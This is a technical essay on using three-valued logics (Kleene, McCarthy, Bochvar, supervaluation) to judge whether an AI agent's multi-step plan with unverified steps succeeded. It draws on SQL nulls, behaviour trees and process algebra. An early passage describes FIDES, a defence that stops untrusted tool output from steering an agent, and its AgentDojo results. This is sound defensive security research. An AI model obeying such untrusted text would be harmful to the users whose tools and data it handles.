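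FIDES contains the spread by hiding data from the model. If a tool result would worsen the conversation's label, the planner stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. A model asked to forward three emails to a colleague can write a call that refers to the emails by their variable names without reading them. The call stays trusted even though the message text is untrusted. If the model needs a fact from the hidden text, a separate model without tools reads the text and answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The label records the format, so a policy can allow a one-word answer but block free text.

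On AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, FIDES with GPT-4o completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both had to obey the policies. With OpenAI's o1 model, the gain was 16%. These figures do not measure the verdict rule itself, because a FIDES label describes where data came from, not whether a step worked. However, they show that an infectious label need not stop an agent if the planner controls how far the label spreads.

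### Asking a language model twice

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) built a reasoner that uses weak Kleene tables and gets its verdicts on individual claims from a language model. For each claim, the model gets one prompt to verify it and a separate prompt to refute it. Each answer is the majority vote over repeated samples. The reasoner then stores both answers so that they cannot change during a proof.

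The two answers distinguish four cases:

- The model can verify the claim and cannot refute it, so the claim counts as true.
- The model can refute it and cannot verify it, so the claim counts as false.
- The model can do neither, which leaves a gap in its knowledge.
- The model says it can do both, which is a contradiction.

Each answer can also take a third value, the infectious one, which means the answer is missing, for example after a timeout or when the model's output doesn't follow the required format.

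The study tested the questioning method on 800 question-and-answer pairs, half from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and half from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged whether each answer was correct. In the baseline, the same models gave a single true-or-false verdict. The study scored the judgments by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for true answers and another for false answers, then averages the two with equal weight.

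Asking twice raised macro-F1 by 0.062 on average. But the method gave no verdict when the model found a gap or a contradiction, so coverage fell from the baseline's 100% to about 54%. It also took roughly twice the time and tokens. Contradictions caused more abstentions than gaps did. In about 30% of cases, the models reported that they could both verify and refute the same answer.

The weak Kleene tables cannot explain the gain. The benchmark scored single claims, so "and" and "or" had nothing to combine, and the infectious value never appeared in 14,400 calls. The improvement came from the paired questions and from leaving out the cases where the two answers did not yield a verdict. It is unclear how much each contributed, because the baseline had to answer every question. A fairer comparison would let the baseline skip the same share of questions, perhaps those on which its repeated answers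 disagreed.

Under the study's definitions, an agent can treat "*x* and *y*" as false when the model can refute *y* but can neither verify nor refute *x*. The reasoner applies the weak "and" to the two verification answers and the weak "or" to the two refutation answers. The (verification, refutation) pairs are (no, no) for *x* and (no, yes) for *y*. "No and no" is no, and "no or yes" is yes. The compound therefore gets (no, yes), or false, which is the strong Kleene result for U ∧ F. Likewise, "*x* or *y*" is true when the model can verify one part and the other is a gap.

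So in this reasoner only a missing answer infects a compound, and ordinary ignorance does not. A missing answer corresponds to the crashed check, one of the four meanings of "unverified". A developer who adopts weak Kleene tables in this form gets strong Kleene behaviour for most of the steps this report marks U.

Allen and colleagues also ran the reasoner on a medical knowledge base with 28 general rules, some of them deliberately wrong. It derived 712 new statements and found 92 contradictions between the knowledge base and the model, including one over the claim that opioids are not addictive. The reasoner could confine these conflicts so that they did not make every other statement provable. But if the model confidently verifies a false claim, the error passes into later conclusions as it would in any other database, and no infectious value marks it.

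### Fallbacks, irrelevant steps and long plans

Critics object that the infectious rule, under which one unverified step leaves the whole plan unverified, ignores fallbacks. Using Bochvar's external "or" to combine a main source with its backup meets this objection, because the combination counts as verified if either one is confirmed. But as the example of the overwritten draft showed, a confirmed backup should count only if the main source cannot change the backup's result.

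A related objection is that an irrelevant step can block a plan. Suppose that the agent also sends a courtesy copy of the report to a colleague (*e*), and nobody confirms that it arrived. Under weak Kleene the whole reimbursement is now unverified. Boem and Bonzio faced the same problem with minor hypotheses, and they limit the infection to the core of a theory. They put an operator, ⋆, in front of each secondary part. It means "not false", so it turns U into T and leaves T and F alone. The plan becomes

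*a* ∧ (*b* ∨ *c*) ∧ *d* ∧ ⋆*e*

and an unconfirmed courtesy copy no longer affects the verdict.

This repair is too strict for a truly optional step, because a copy that is known to have failed still makes the plan fail. The operator also breaks monotonicity, as any rule that skips unverified steps does. The logic does not identify which steps are secondary, so a developer has to decide, which is risky if a supposedly minor step can write to something important. Putting one ⋆ around a group of steps is also unsafe. If one step in the group has failed and another is unverified, the weak tables make the group U, and ⋆ turns it into T.

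The objection from long plans is partly misdirected. Suppose a plan has 50 necessary steps, and each independently has a 1% chance of failing and a 5% chance of staying unverified. The chance that all 50 are verified is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. Only better checks or fewer steps would get more plans through the gate, because changing the tables makes no difference to that number in any plain chain.

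The rules differ in how many failures they report. Strong Kleene returns F for about 40% of such plans and U for 56%, while weak Kleene returns F for only 3% and U for 92%. A team that gets U for nine plans out of ten learns little from that result and may start to ignore it.

An agent can use a U by continuing to work without treating the doubtful step as settled. *From Knowledge to Conjectures* (Vitali, 2026) develops logics for this kind of reasoning, with weak Kleene logic as one possible base. A conjecture keeps all the established facts and adds an assumption that they leave open. Its consequences remain separate from the facts until an operation called "settle" adds the assumption to the facts. For example, an agent could prepare the expense report assuming the rate is right, but file it only after someone confirms the rate.

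The more general reply to all three objections is to limit the rule to steps that share state, meaning data that one step can change and another relies on. A developer would divide the plan into groups of such steps, then apply the weak tables within each group and the strong tables between groups. The combined rule is still monotone because both sets of tables are. In the invoice plan, two exchange-rate tools that write to the same draft form a group, so one unverified source makes the rate U. If the tools only return numbers, they stay separate, and a confirmed backup is enough.

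Grouping also makes the verdicts on long plans more informative. If the 50 steps fall into ten independent groups of five, each group has a 77% chance of containing no unverified step. The combined rule returns F for about 33% of plans, close to the 40% under strong Kleene and far above the 3% under weak Kleene. A reviewer can also focus on the two or three groups that contain an unverified step.

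Drawing the boundaries is the hard part. FIDES requires a specification of what each tool may read and write, and the label would not cover an undeclared side effect. The conversation is also shared state. In an ordinary agent loop, the model reads every earlier tool result before it writes the next call, so a wrong exchange rate can influence a step that never touches the draft report. Dividing the files and databases into separate groups does not remove that connection, so the planner also has to control which results the model sees.

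## The view that an unverified step counts only if it could change the outcome

Once steps are grouped by shared state, the strong Kleene tables determine how to combine the groups. Kleene justified these tables with reasons from the theory of computation, which fit a half-finished agent job better than arguments about meaningless sentences do.

### Computations that have not returned

Kleene introduced the tables in 1938 and set out the argument for them in his textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics* (1952). Suppose a program finds the value of "*x* or *y*" by running one computation for *x* and another for *y*, and either may run forever. While the computation for *x* is still running, no general method can determine whether it will ever finish. For Kleene, U therefore means "only the absence of information" about *x*.

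If the program returns T for the compound at that point, it has used no information about *x*, so the answer must still be right whether *x* later turns out to be true or false. Kleene calls a table regular if U in one position may give T only when both T and F in that position give T, and may give F only when both give F. The weak tables meet this condition trivially. The strong tables also meet it, and they let the program stop as soon as *y* returns T.

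An agent waiting for a payment ledger is in the same position, since it cannot tell a slow response from a lost one. Kleene also allowed U to mean "unknown" relative to a fixed state of knowledge, such as what is known after running each computation to a certain stage, or to mark a value that someone chooses to disregard for the moment. These readings cover a pending or missing check, but not a meaningless claim, because no later result could change that U to T or F.

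### Why a definite verdict stands

The strong tables are monotone, meaning resolving an unverified step never changes a verdict of T or F. The proof starts with single connectives.

1. "And" returns T only if both parts are T, so nothing is left to resolve. It returns F only if some part is F, and that part stays F whatever happens to the other.
2. "Or" works the same way with T and F exchanged.
3. "Not" returns T or F only if its one part is already F or T.

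When some unverified steps get a result, the whole plan either keeps its verdict or moves from U to a definite one. This is true first of each innermost compound. The next compound out then has parts that have changed only in this way, so the same holds for it, and for each larger compound up to the plan itself.

The strong tables for "and" and "or" also contain as many definite verdicts as a monotone table can. Ordinary logic fixes the four entries whose inputs don't include U, and monotonicity then limits the other five. For "and", the limits are as follows.

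| Entry | Results once every U is resolved | What a monotone table may return |
|---|---|---|
| T ∧ U, U ∧ T | T or F | U |
| U ∧ U | T or F | U |
| F ∧ U, U ∧ F | F in every case | F or U |

If T ∧ U were T, for instance, the verdict would have to stay T when the second part turned out false, but T ∧ F is false in ordinary logic. Only the two entries in the last row leave a choice, so there are exactly four monotone tables for "and". Strong Kleene gives F for both entries, so no monotone table gives a definite verdict where strong Kleene gives U. Exchanging T and F proves the same for "or".

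An agent that checks steps late can therefore act as soon as the plan's verdict is definite, whatever order the results arrive in, and cancel any checks still running for that verdict. The tables don't specify how long to wait, but a harness that stops waiting for a slow check should leave the step at U, because marking it F would break monotonicity.

### Missing values in databases

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, has used strong Kleene logic for decades. It marks a missing entry as NULL, and comparing anything with NULL gives "unknown". Aref, Libkin and Martens (2026) point out in *Time to Move on* that SQL then treats "unknown" in two different ways. A query's WHERE clause keeps a row only if the condition is true, while a constraint on a table accepts a row unless the condition is false. If the condition is "the amount is at most $500", a search leaves out an expense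 with a missing amount, but a constraint lets it into the table.

In *Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls*, Guagliardo and Libkin show how a missing value can produce a wrong answer. Their example is a bookshop with three orders, two payments and two customers, John and Mary. John paid for the first order and Mary for the second, so a query for unpaid orders correctly returns the third. Suppose the order number in Mary's payment is missing. The same query then returns nothing, which is cautious but defensible, because Mary could have paid for either of the last two orders. But a query for customers who have not placed an order now wrongly returns Mary.

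The second result comes from how SQL handles U, not from the tables. SQL first looks for an order that matches Mary's payment. Each comparison with the missing number is U, so the inner query discards it as if it were F. The outer query then tests whether no match exists and gets T. Libkin (2015), in *SQL's Three-Valued Logic and Certain Answers*, traces such errors to this mixture of three-valued and two-valued logic. Negating U gives U, but if U has already been converted to F, negating it gives T. Bochvar's assertion operator causes the same error when it is applied before a negation.

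Database researchers judge a query's result against its "certain answers", which hold however the missing values are filled in. If the query contains no negation, every answer SQL returns is certain. With negation, SQL can return answers that are not certain and miss ones that are. Libkin proved that keeping all three truth values (true, false and unknown) until the end, with more careful rules for comparing entries, removes the answers that are not certain. One of those rules gives each missing value its own label, so that it always equals itself, whereas SQL treats even that comparison as unknown.

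The first version of this repair was too slow to use, and some queries ran out of memory on tables with fewer than a thousand rows. A later version rewrites the query to look for possible matches instead of proving that none exists. In tests that Guagliardo and Libkin report, it added 1% to 4% to the running time for the largest group of queries. A second group ran faster than the original queries, and a third ran at a quarter to half the original speed.

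Aref and colleagues would abandon the third value, U. They report that three-valued and ordinary logic give the same results on all but one of the queries in two standard benchmarks, TPC-H and TPC-DS, and that users in a survey preferred the ordinary version by about two to one. The choice of logic therefore seldom changes a result on these benchmarks, but a result that both logics give may still be wrong. *Knowledge-Preserving Certain Answers for SQL-like Queries* (Toussaint, Guagliardo and Libkin, 2020) cites an experiment in which common benchmark queries with negation gave unreliable results. An agent also needs U to decide what to check next.

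Their other complaint, that NULL has too many meanings, is harder to answer. A survey of database practitioners found 23 uses of it, including "not applicable", "no information" and "dirty data". No truth table can treat all of these correctly, so a harness should record why a step is unverified as well as marking it U.

### Partly known systems and policies

Engineers use the same logic to examine unfinished designs. A model checker such as NuSMV tests a property such as "no invoice is paid twice" by exploring the states a system can reach. A three-valued model checker accepts a description with gaps, for example one that doesn't say whether the payment module retries after a timeout. If the checker finds a double payment that does not involve the module, the property is F. If the known parts rule out a double payment, it is T. Either verdict holds however the design is completed, while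 U means the engineer needs to fill in more detail. Libkin names model checking as one of two neighbouring fields where reasoning with more than two values has proved very useful.

*Denotational Semantics for ODRL* (Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues, 2026) uses strong Kleene logic to compare data-sharing policies. In its example, a Bavarian library offers German-language manuscripts to users in Europe for non-commercial purposes, and a French archive asks for access in French for scientific research. The locations are compatible. It is unknown whether the purposes are, because the available classification doesn't specify whether scientific research is commercial. The languages conflict, which is enough for the system to reject the request without anyone resolving the question about purpose.

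Mustafa and colleagues give three reasons for their choice. A reported conflict must be real however the gaps are filled, new facts must never reverse a definite verdict, and the program must be able to combine verdicts without examining every way of filling the gaps. They rejected Bochvar's tables, which make "compatible or unknown" unknown, as too conservative. Their guarantee assumes that the stored facts may be incomplete but are not wrong, and that facts about one part of a policy, such as language, do not constrain another, such as location. An agent's developer would also need to check both assumptions.

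### Planning with unknown facts

STRIPS, a planning system from 1971, describes each action by its preconditions and by the facts it makes true or false. *Representing Uncertainty in Simple Planners* (Goldman and Boddy, 1994) extends this scheme to three values by keeping separate lists of true, false and unknown facts. The planner can use an action only if the lists satisfy its preconditions, so it cannot use an action that requires a clear road if "the road is clear" is on the unknown list. After each action, the planner moves the affected facts to the appropriate lists. An action can lose information by moving a fact from "true" to "unknown".

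To learn something, the planner uses an observation with several possible outcomes. For example, listening to the weather report requires being at home and not knowing whether a storm is coming, and its outcome is either "storm" or "no storm". Without the requirement of not knowing, the planner could build a plan that repeats the observation until it gets the outcome the plan needs. This precondition is not monotone, since it stops holding once the planner learns the answer. That causes no problem here because the precondition determines whether to make the observation, not whether the plan has succeeded.

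The plan then branches, and it counts as complete only if every branch reaches the goal. Goldman and Boddy's planner, Plinth, works this way. They were applying it to image processing for NASA, where an operation to clean up an image may fail and need a remedy. Planning for every outcome takes more work than planning for the expected one, but the agent doesn't have to stop and replan when a step doesn't go as expected.

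### A follow-up question for every "Maybe"

*Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering* (Erwin, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses U to decide what to ask a person. It answers questions such as whether somebody qualifies for a government benefit. A language model turns the policy into yes-or-no questions and joins them into a formula with "and", "or" and "not". A second, smaller model compares each question with the user's description and returns True, False or Maybe (U). The system combines these values using the strong Kleene tables. It answers yes or no if the result is True or False, and asks a follow-up question if the result is Maybe.

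The program chooses the question by removing every part of the formula that already has a definite value, then taking the first basic question that remains. In the invoice plan with neither exchange rate confirmed (*a* = T, *b* = U, *c* = F, *d* = T), it would select *b*, the only step whose result can change the verdict.

Erwin and colleagues tested the system on ShARC, a collection of questions about policies from government websites. For each item, the system had to choose between yes, no, irrelevant and a follow-up question. With only 20 examples in its language model's prompt, it was right 79.0% of the time on the development set and 70.2% on the test set. BiAE, a system trained on thousands of examples, scored 80.5% and 77.9%. The experiment didn't compare different truth tables, so it shows that such a system can run on the strong tables but not that they outperform others.

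Most of the errors arose before the tables were applied or in the formula itself. Of the 160 errors that the researchers inspected, 29% came from a wrong formula, 28% from a wrong answer to a single question and 19% from a poor division of the policy into questions. In a separate test, the best model wrote a correct formula about 92% of the time when it was given the right questions. When the models also had to write the questions, the best scores fell to around 45%. A developer who lets a model write the plan's formula should therefore expect more errors from the formula than from the choice of logic.

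About 36% of the inspected errors were arguably not errors. One policy offered disaster loans to repair or replace a home or personal property. The user had not mentioned needing either, so the system asked, but its question counted as wrong because the dataset's answer presupposed the need. Evaluators who reward a direct answer in such cases penalise an agent for reporting U.

### When both branches work

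The strong tables have a known gap. Consider the instruction "if the file exists, append to it; otherwise, create it". Let *e* mean that the file exists, *p* that appending works when it does, and *q* that creating works when it doesn't. The plan is

(*e* ∧ *p*) ∨ (¬*e* ∧ *q*)

Suppose a checker has verified *p* and *q*, but nobody knows whether the file exists. The plan succeeds either way, yet strong Kleene logic evaluates its success as (U ∧ T) ∨ (U ∧ T) = U ∨ U = U, meaning unknown.

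Circuit designers know this formula as a multiplexer, which uses one signal to select between two others. Ikenmeyer, Komarath and colleagues (2017) call the failure a hazard in *On the complexity of hazard-free circuits*. A circuit has a hazard when it returns U even though every way of resolving the uncertain signals gives the same output. A single "and" or "or" has no hazards, but a formula built from them may, as *On the Complexity of Hazard-Free Formulas* (2024) notes. Kleene's textbook contains a smaller example. In ordinary logic, "*x* and (*y* or not *y*)" is equivalent to *x*, but if *x* is T and *y* is U, the longer formula is U.

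The verdict also depends on how the programmer writes the plan. The following three formulas are equivalent in ordinary logic, and *e* is unknown in each.

| Formula | *p* and *q* both verified | *p* and *q* both failed |
|---|---|---|
| (*e* ∧ *p*) ∨ (¬*e* ∧ *q*) | U | F |
| (*e* → *p*) ∧ (¬*e* → *q*) | T | U |
| (*e* ∧ *p*) ∨ (¬*e* ∧ *q*) ∨ (*p* ∧ *q*) | T | F |

So two programmers could give the same agent the same instruction and get different verdicts. The third formula fixes this by adding the case where both branches work.

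The gap can appear only if the same unverified claim occurs both with and without a negation. Moving every "not" inward until it applies to single letters doesn't change a strong Kleene verdict. If each unverified letter then occurs in only one form, setting the plain ones to T and the negated ones to F turns every U in the formula into T, including the verdict of a plan that was U. The opposite settings turn the same verdict into F. So if the unverified claims can turn out independently, both outcomes are possible and U is the right verdict. The invoice plan contains no negation, so under the same condition, all 27 of its unverified combinations could turn out either T or F.

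### Checking every possibility

Supervaluation, which van Fraassen introduced in 1966, closes the gap for any formula. It replaces the U's with every combination of T and F and evaluates each result with ordinary logic. If all the evaluations agree, the plan gets that verdict. Otherwise it gets U. In the file example, the plan is verified because it evaluates to T whether *e* is T or F.

Ikenmeyer and colleagues show that, of all monotone rules, supervaluation gives a definite verdict on a whole formula in the most cases. No truth table can reproduce its results, because "the file exists or it doesn't" and "the file exists or the server is down" may both have the form U ∨ U, but supervaluation returns T for the first and U for the second. It must also exclude combinations that cannot occur. If an invoice is certainly in one of two folders, the case in which it is in neither should not count.

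With *k* unverified steps, the program has 2ᵏ combinations to check, which is 1,024 for ten steps and over a million for twenty. Deciding whether a formula is true in every combination is coNP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Computing certain answers for database queries is hard for the same reason. Mustafa and colleagues rejected supervaluation for their policy checker because it would require reasoning about every possible completion of the stored facts.

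Rewriting the formula in advance, as in the third row of the table, only moves the computational work elsewhere. A formula or circuit without hazards always exists, but Ikenmeyer and colleagues prove that it can be exponentially larger than the original. Detecting whether a circuit has a hazard is NP-complete, even when only one input is unknown. If the number of unknowns has a fixed limit, however, the hazard-free circuit is only polynomially larger than the original.

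Most agent plans are small enough to avoid these extremes. A program only has to try every combination of true and false for the unverified letters that occur both plain and negated, and it can use the strong tables for the rest. The file plan has one such letter, so it takes two evaluations. A plan with 20 unverified steps and three such letters takes eight evaluations instead of about a million.

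Conformant planning avoids the question by replacing the plan with a sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting state, without any observation along the way. For the file, one such plan is a single command that opens it for appending and creates it if it is missing. Goldman and Boddy mention a robot that drives into a wall to reduce uncertainty about its position, since it ends up at the wall wherever it started.

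Supervaluation can show that the branching plan will succeed, but the software must still find out whether the file exists before it can choose a branch. The conformant plan works even if the software can't find this out. Finding a conformant plan is harder than ordinary planning because the planner must track every possible state of the world, and *n* unknown facts allow up to 2ⁿ states. In the worst case, the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the problem, whereas ordinary STRIPS planning needs only polynomial memory.

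### When the agent used the unverified alternative

The main objection to the strong tables is that they can assign T to a set of fallbacks even when the agent used an unverified one. Suppose an invoice is for 1,000 euros. The main source gives an unverified rate of $1.20 per euro, and a checker confirms the backup's rate of $1.10. Strong Kleene makes *b* ∨ *c* true because the backup's rate is confirmed, even if the agent used the main source and filed a claim for $1,200 instead of $1,100.

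Supervaluation doesn't help, since *b* ∨ *c* is true whether the main source is right or wrong. The weak tables don't help either. They return U while the main rate is unverified, but once a checker proves that the filed figure is wrong, they return F ∨ T = T, and the plan becomes verified.

The fault lies in the formula. *b* ∨ *c* means that at least one source supplied a correct rate, but the report needs the rate that the agent used to be correct. Let *m* mean that the agent used the main source. The condition should then be

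(*m* ∧ *b*) ∨ (¬*m* ∧ *c*)

If the backup is confirmed and the log shows that the agent used the main source, the formulas give these verdicts.

| Main source | *b* ∨ *c*, strong Kleene | *b* ∨ *c*, weak Kleene | Formula with *m*, strong Kleene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | T | T | T |
| Unverified | T | U | U |
| Failed | T | T | F |

Only the last column is right in every row. The corrected formula is another multiplexer, so the gap returns if the log is missing. If both rates are confirmed but *m* is unknown, strong Kleene returns U, and the program has to try both values of *m* to get T. Writing such a formula for every choice in a long plan is tedious, and a record of which results each step used can replace these formulas.

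The objection also applies to damage that an unverified step may have done. Suppose a bank transfer to a supplier times out, and the agent then pays by card and receives a confirmation. "The transfer or the card payment went through" is correctly T, but the supplier may have received the money twice. If the job is to pay once, the formula should be "exactly one", written (*b* ∧ ¬*c*) ∨ (¬*b* ∧ *c*). With the transfer (*b*) unverified and the card payment (*c*) verified, this is U. Mustafa and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their policies, where establishing "exactly one" takes stronger evidence than establishing "at least one" because it requires ruling out the alternatives.

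Other kinds of damage need their own letters. For example, if the main exchange-rate tool can write to the draft report, the developer can add *h*, "the main source left the draft unchanged", as another necessary step. The plan then stays at U while *h* is unverified. This works only for damage the developer has foreseen, so grouping steps under the weak tables is safer for tools with many possible side effects.

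A gate that opens on a strong Kleene T is safe under four conditions:

- Every T and F is correct. With "or", a single mistaken T is enough to open the gate. If five alternatives have all failed and a checker wrongly verifies each with an independent probability of 5%, at least one gets a T about 23% of the time.
- The formula says what the job requires, including which alternative the agent used and whether more than one may take effect.
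- No unverified step can change anything that a verified step relies on, including after the check.
- U stays U until the gate, so that no "not" can turn a missing answer into a confirmation.

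## The view that the order of steps decides

Under the strong Kleene tables, a plan is a set of claims that a checker can settle in any order, while in McCarthy's logic it is a sequence of events. If the first necessary step fails, the agent stops, and doubts about later steps no longer matter. If nobody can tell whether the first step worked, the agent can't safely start the second, so the plan stays unverified even if the second step was bound to fail.

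### Evaluation that stops early

McCarthy needed this rule for LISP, a programming language in which a function can call itself. His definition of the factorial *n*! is "if *n* = 0 then 1, otherwise *n* · (*n* − 1)!". For *n* = 0, the computer returns 1 and never evaluates 0 · (−1)!, which is undefined. If one undefined part made the whole expression undefined, no factorial would have a value. McCarthy called the resulting dependence on order "desirable" because it matched what the computer did.

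C, Lisp, Haskell and many other languages evaluate "and" and "or" this way, which programmers call short-circuit evaluation. It saves time and lets an earlier part of a condition prevent an error in a later part. For example, the condition "the invoice has items, and their average price is below $50" never divides by zero, because the computer works out the average only if there are items. If the two parts were reversed, an empty invoice would cause an error.

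The order also determines which actions happen. Bergstra and Ponse point out that evaluating "*x* and false" requires evaluating *x*, while evaluating "false and *x*" does not. If *x* sends a payment, both expressions are false, but only the first sends it. They also distinguish logics in which the computer stores each result from logics in which it doesn't. When results aren't stored, even "*x* and *x*" can differ from *x*, since running *x* once may change what happens the next time. A harness should therefore store the result of a step instead of running the step again to check it.

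McCarthy's "if" has a drawback. In the earlier example of appending to a file or creating it, the instruction has no defined value when nobody knows whether the file exists, even if both branches would work. *A Denotational Engineering of Programming Languages* (2019) deals with this by requiring the programmer to prove, before each branch, that its condition will come out true or false. Ordinary logic would not require this proof. For an agent, the equivalent is to confirm that the payment records are available before checking them to see whether the company has paid.

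### Behaviour trees

Behaviour trees apply the same rule to actions that take time. Developers use them to control game characters and robots, and can use them for software agents too. The control program repeatedly sends a signal, called a tick, down from the top of the tree. Each leaf performs an action or tests a condition, and returns success, failure or running.

The nodes above the leaves combine these statuses. A sequence node ticks its children from left to right. As *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures* (2021) defines it, the node immediately returns the first failure or running status it receives. It returns success only if every child succeeds. A fallback node works the same way with success and failure swapped.

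If success is T, running is U and failure is F, these are McCarthy's tables. De Souza (2020), in *Implementing Behavior Trees using Three-Valued Logic*, sets them out and implements them in a library with C#'s ordinary "and" and "or" operators. The library also has two connectives with strong Kleene tables for actions that may run at the same time. A developer can therefore use McCarthy's "or" for fallbacks that the agent tries in turn and Kleene's for fallbacks that it starts together.

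The invoice plan becomes a sequence (find the invoice, get a rate, file the report) with a fallback node for the rate. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022) states that a fallback node's second child runs only when the first returns failure. If the main source hangs, it returns running at every tick, so the backup never starts. This is right for payments, where starting the backup early risks paying twice. But asking two sources for an exchange rate does no harm and waiting only wastes time, so the parallel "or" is the better choice there.

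*Task Planning with Belief Behavior Trees* (2020) describes a "skipper" node, which passes over a running child and ticks the next one. The node would get the agent to the backup rate, but it isn't monotone. It returns success when the main source is running and the backup is confirmed, but failure if the main source then fails.

De Souza's "condone" operator, which turns F into T and leaves U unchanged, is more useful. It suits the courtesy copy of the expense report, because a copy that fails no longer makes the plan fail. Unlike Boem and Bonzio's "not false" operator, it is monotone. However, the agent has to wait for the copy to succeed or fail.

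Behaviour trees handle steps still in progress better than steps nobody can check. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) notes that condition nodes return only success or failure. If the payment records are unavailable, neither status fits the condition "the company has already paid". The developer has to choose one anyway, and the wrong choice can lead to a second payment. If an action has ended without confirmation, returning "running" makes the tree wait, but waiting won't settle whether the action succeeded unless someone checks.

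### A planner that ignores the queue

Published definitions of the sequence node disagree about a combination that seems harmless, a failed child next to a running one.

| Definition of a sequence | First child failed, second running | First child running, second failed | Matching logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the first status that is not success | F | U | McCarthy |
| Fail if any child fails | F | F | Strong Kleene |
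| Keep running if any child is running | U | U | Weak Kleene |

*Verifying Safety of Behaviour Trees in Event-B* (2022) gives the last wording, and *Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis* (Matheu, Baras and Belta, 2026) gives the middle one. The three definitions agree in ordinary left-to-right execution, because the node stops at the first child that doesn't succeed and so never has a failed child and a running child in the same tick. They differ only when a status comes from another source, such as an earlier tick, a child running in parallel, or a checker that examines later steps anyway.

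Matheu and colleagues use the strong Kleene reading to plan routes for simulated robots. They write F, U and T as −1, 0 and 1, and an optimisation program looks for the movements that give the whole tree a value of 1 with the least effort. Time supplies the order that the strong tables lack. For a sequence of two tasks, the program looks for a moment *τ* that splits the route so that the first part completes *x* and the rest completes *y*:

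Seq(*x*, *y*) = max over *τ* of min(*x* up to *τ*, *y* after *τ*)

In one test, a robot had to visit A and then B, stopping at a charger, C, in between if its battery was below 80%. The program found the best 25-step route in 97 seconds. The method suits short plans, because the number of constraints grows roughly as *N*ᵏ⁺¹ for *N* time steps and *k* tasks in a sequence.

For a fallback, the formula uses "max" instead of "min", so *y* can count even if *x* has not failed. Matheu and colleagues allow a measurement too close to its threshold to count as U. Suppose the battery reading is that close. If a route passes through the charger, the fallback "battery at least 80%, or visit C" equals U ∨ T = T, and the planner can accept the route. During execution, a tree that follows McCarthy's rule would stop at the battery test and never send the robot to the charger.

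The planner's result is sound, because a robot that has visited the charger meets the requirement whatever its battery level was. But the result applies only if the robot follows the planned route. If a behaviour tree controls the robot directly, the developer has to add an instruction to recharge when the battery reading is unclear.

### Errors in a choice between processes

The options in a choice don't have to be ordered. Researchers in process algebra, a family of notations for systems in which several things can happen at once, have disagreed about how an error in one option affects the others.

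Bergstra and Ponse (1998), in *Bochvar-McCarthy Logic and Process Algebra*, take the severe view. They write *x* + *y* for a choice between two processes and *φ* :→ *x* for "if *φ*, do *x*". If *φ* is false, the option becomes δ, an inactive process, and drops out of the choice. If evaluating *φ* produces an error, the option becomes μ, and the whole choice goes with it:

*x* + δ = *x*

*x* + μ = μ

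These equations determine the truth tables, giving the system Bochvar's "or" and McCarthy's "and". U stands for an erroneous condition. A choice between "if T, do *x*" and "if U, do *x*" is *x* + μ, which is μ. The same choice should also equal "if (T or U), do *x*", so "T or U" must be U. In "if F, then if U, do *x*", the program never evaluates the inner condition, so nothing happens and there is no error. "F and U" must therefore be F when F comes first.

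An erroneous condition also ruins any process running in parallel with it. But an error that comes after an action does no damage until that action happens. In one of their examples, a counter at zero works normally until it receives the command "down", and only then becomes μ.

Bergstra and Ponse had in mind errors that are easy to detect, such as a reference to an instruction that doesn't exist. A crash of this kind in one option destroys the whole choice. For a computation that never finishes, they mention a related logic with a separate value, which makes that option inactive and leaves the other one open. A behaviour tree does the reverse, because the backup starts when a tool crashes and reports failure, but can't start while the tool hangs.

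Aldini and Mezzina (2025), in *Formalizing Errors in CCS with 3-Valued Logic*, reject the rule that an error must ruin every alternative. They work in CCS, another process algebra, and apply their theory to an application built from small services that communicate over a network. If one of the two exchange-rate services crashes, the other should still answer. The rule makes more sense inside a single program, where an error in one condition may mean that the program itself is faulty.

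### When "error or true" can be either

If the other branch can continue, the truth table has no single result for a choice between an option with an error and one without. The system may pick the good option and carry on, or pick the bad one and fail. *A Logical 3-valued Semantics for Nondeterministic Choice*, by Aldini, Mezzina and two colleagues, therefore defines an "or" that permits both T and U as results for "U or T" and for "T or U". The result T comes from strong Kleene logic, and U comes from Bochvar's logic.

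They give the connective two readings. In the dynamic reading, each "or" in a formula can resolve either way, independently of the others. In the static reading, the system follows one policy throughout, though an observer may not know which. Each of the two open entries can be T or U, so there are four possible policies, which correspond to the four monotone tables.

So when the first option in a fallback might hang, the verdict depends on how the harness schedules the steps as well as on their statuses. If the harness starts both exchange-rate sources and takes the first answer, a working backup is enough. If it picks one source and waits, the result depends on which one it picks. If it always waits for the main source, the backup never helps. A gate can't open on a verdict that is only possibly T, so a developer who doesn't know the schedule has to treat the result as U, just as the weak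 table would. Starting both sources together improves the verdict more than any change to the table would.

Aldini and colleagues also offer a version with three separate error values, which suits a harness that knows what went wrong:

- A Kleene-type error does no harm if an alternative succeeds, in either order. An inconclusive query to one of two ledgers could count as this type.
- A McCarthy-type error blocks an alternative only if the error comes first. A lookup that hangs would fit.
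- A Bochvar-type error ruins the compound wherever it occurs, even next to a success. This is the value for a tool that may have corrupted shared data.

### The same steps in another order

The obvious way to test McCarthy's logic is to reorder a plan's steps and check whether the change in verdict makes sense. The change does make sense during execution. If an agent looks up the rate before the invoice and gets stuck on the rate, it has not yet discovered that the invoice is wrong, so U accurately describes its position.

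After the job, the result is odd. Suppose that an auditor has a verdict for every step in a chain of necessary steps, of which *f* failed and *u* are unverified. Under McCarthy's rule, the first step that isn't verified decides. If the auditor reads the steps in random order, each of these *f* + *u* steps is equally likely to come first, so the chance of the verdict F is

*f* / (*f* + *u*)

If a plan has one failed step and three unverified ones, the chance of marking it failed is 25%. Three out of four auditors would call the plan unverified despite having proof that it failed, whereas strong Kleene logic always gives F.

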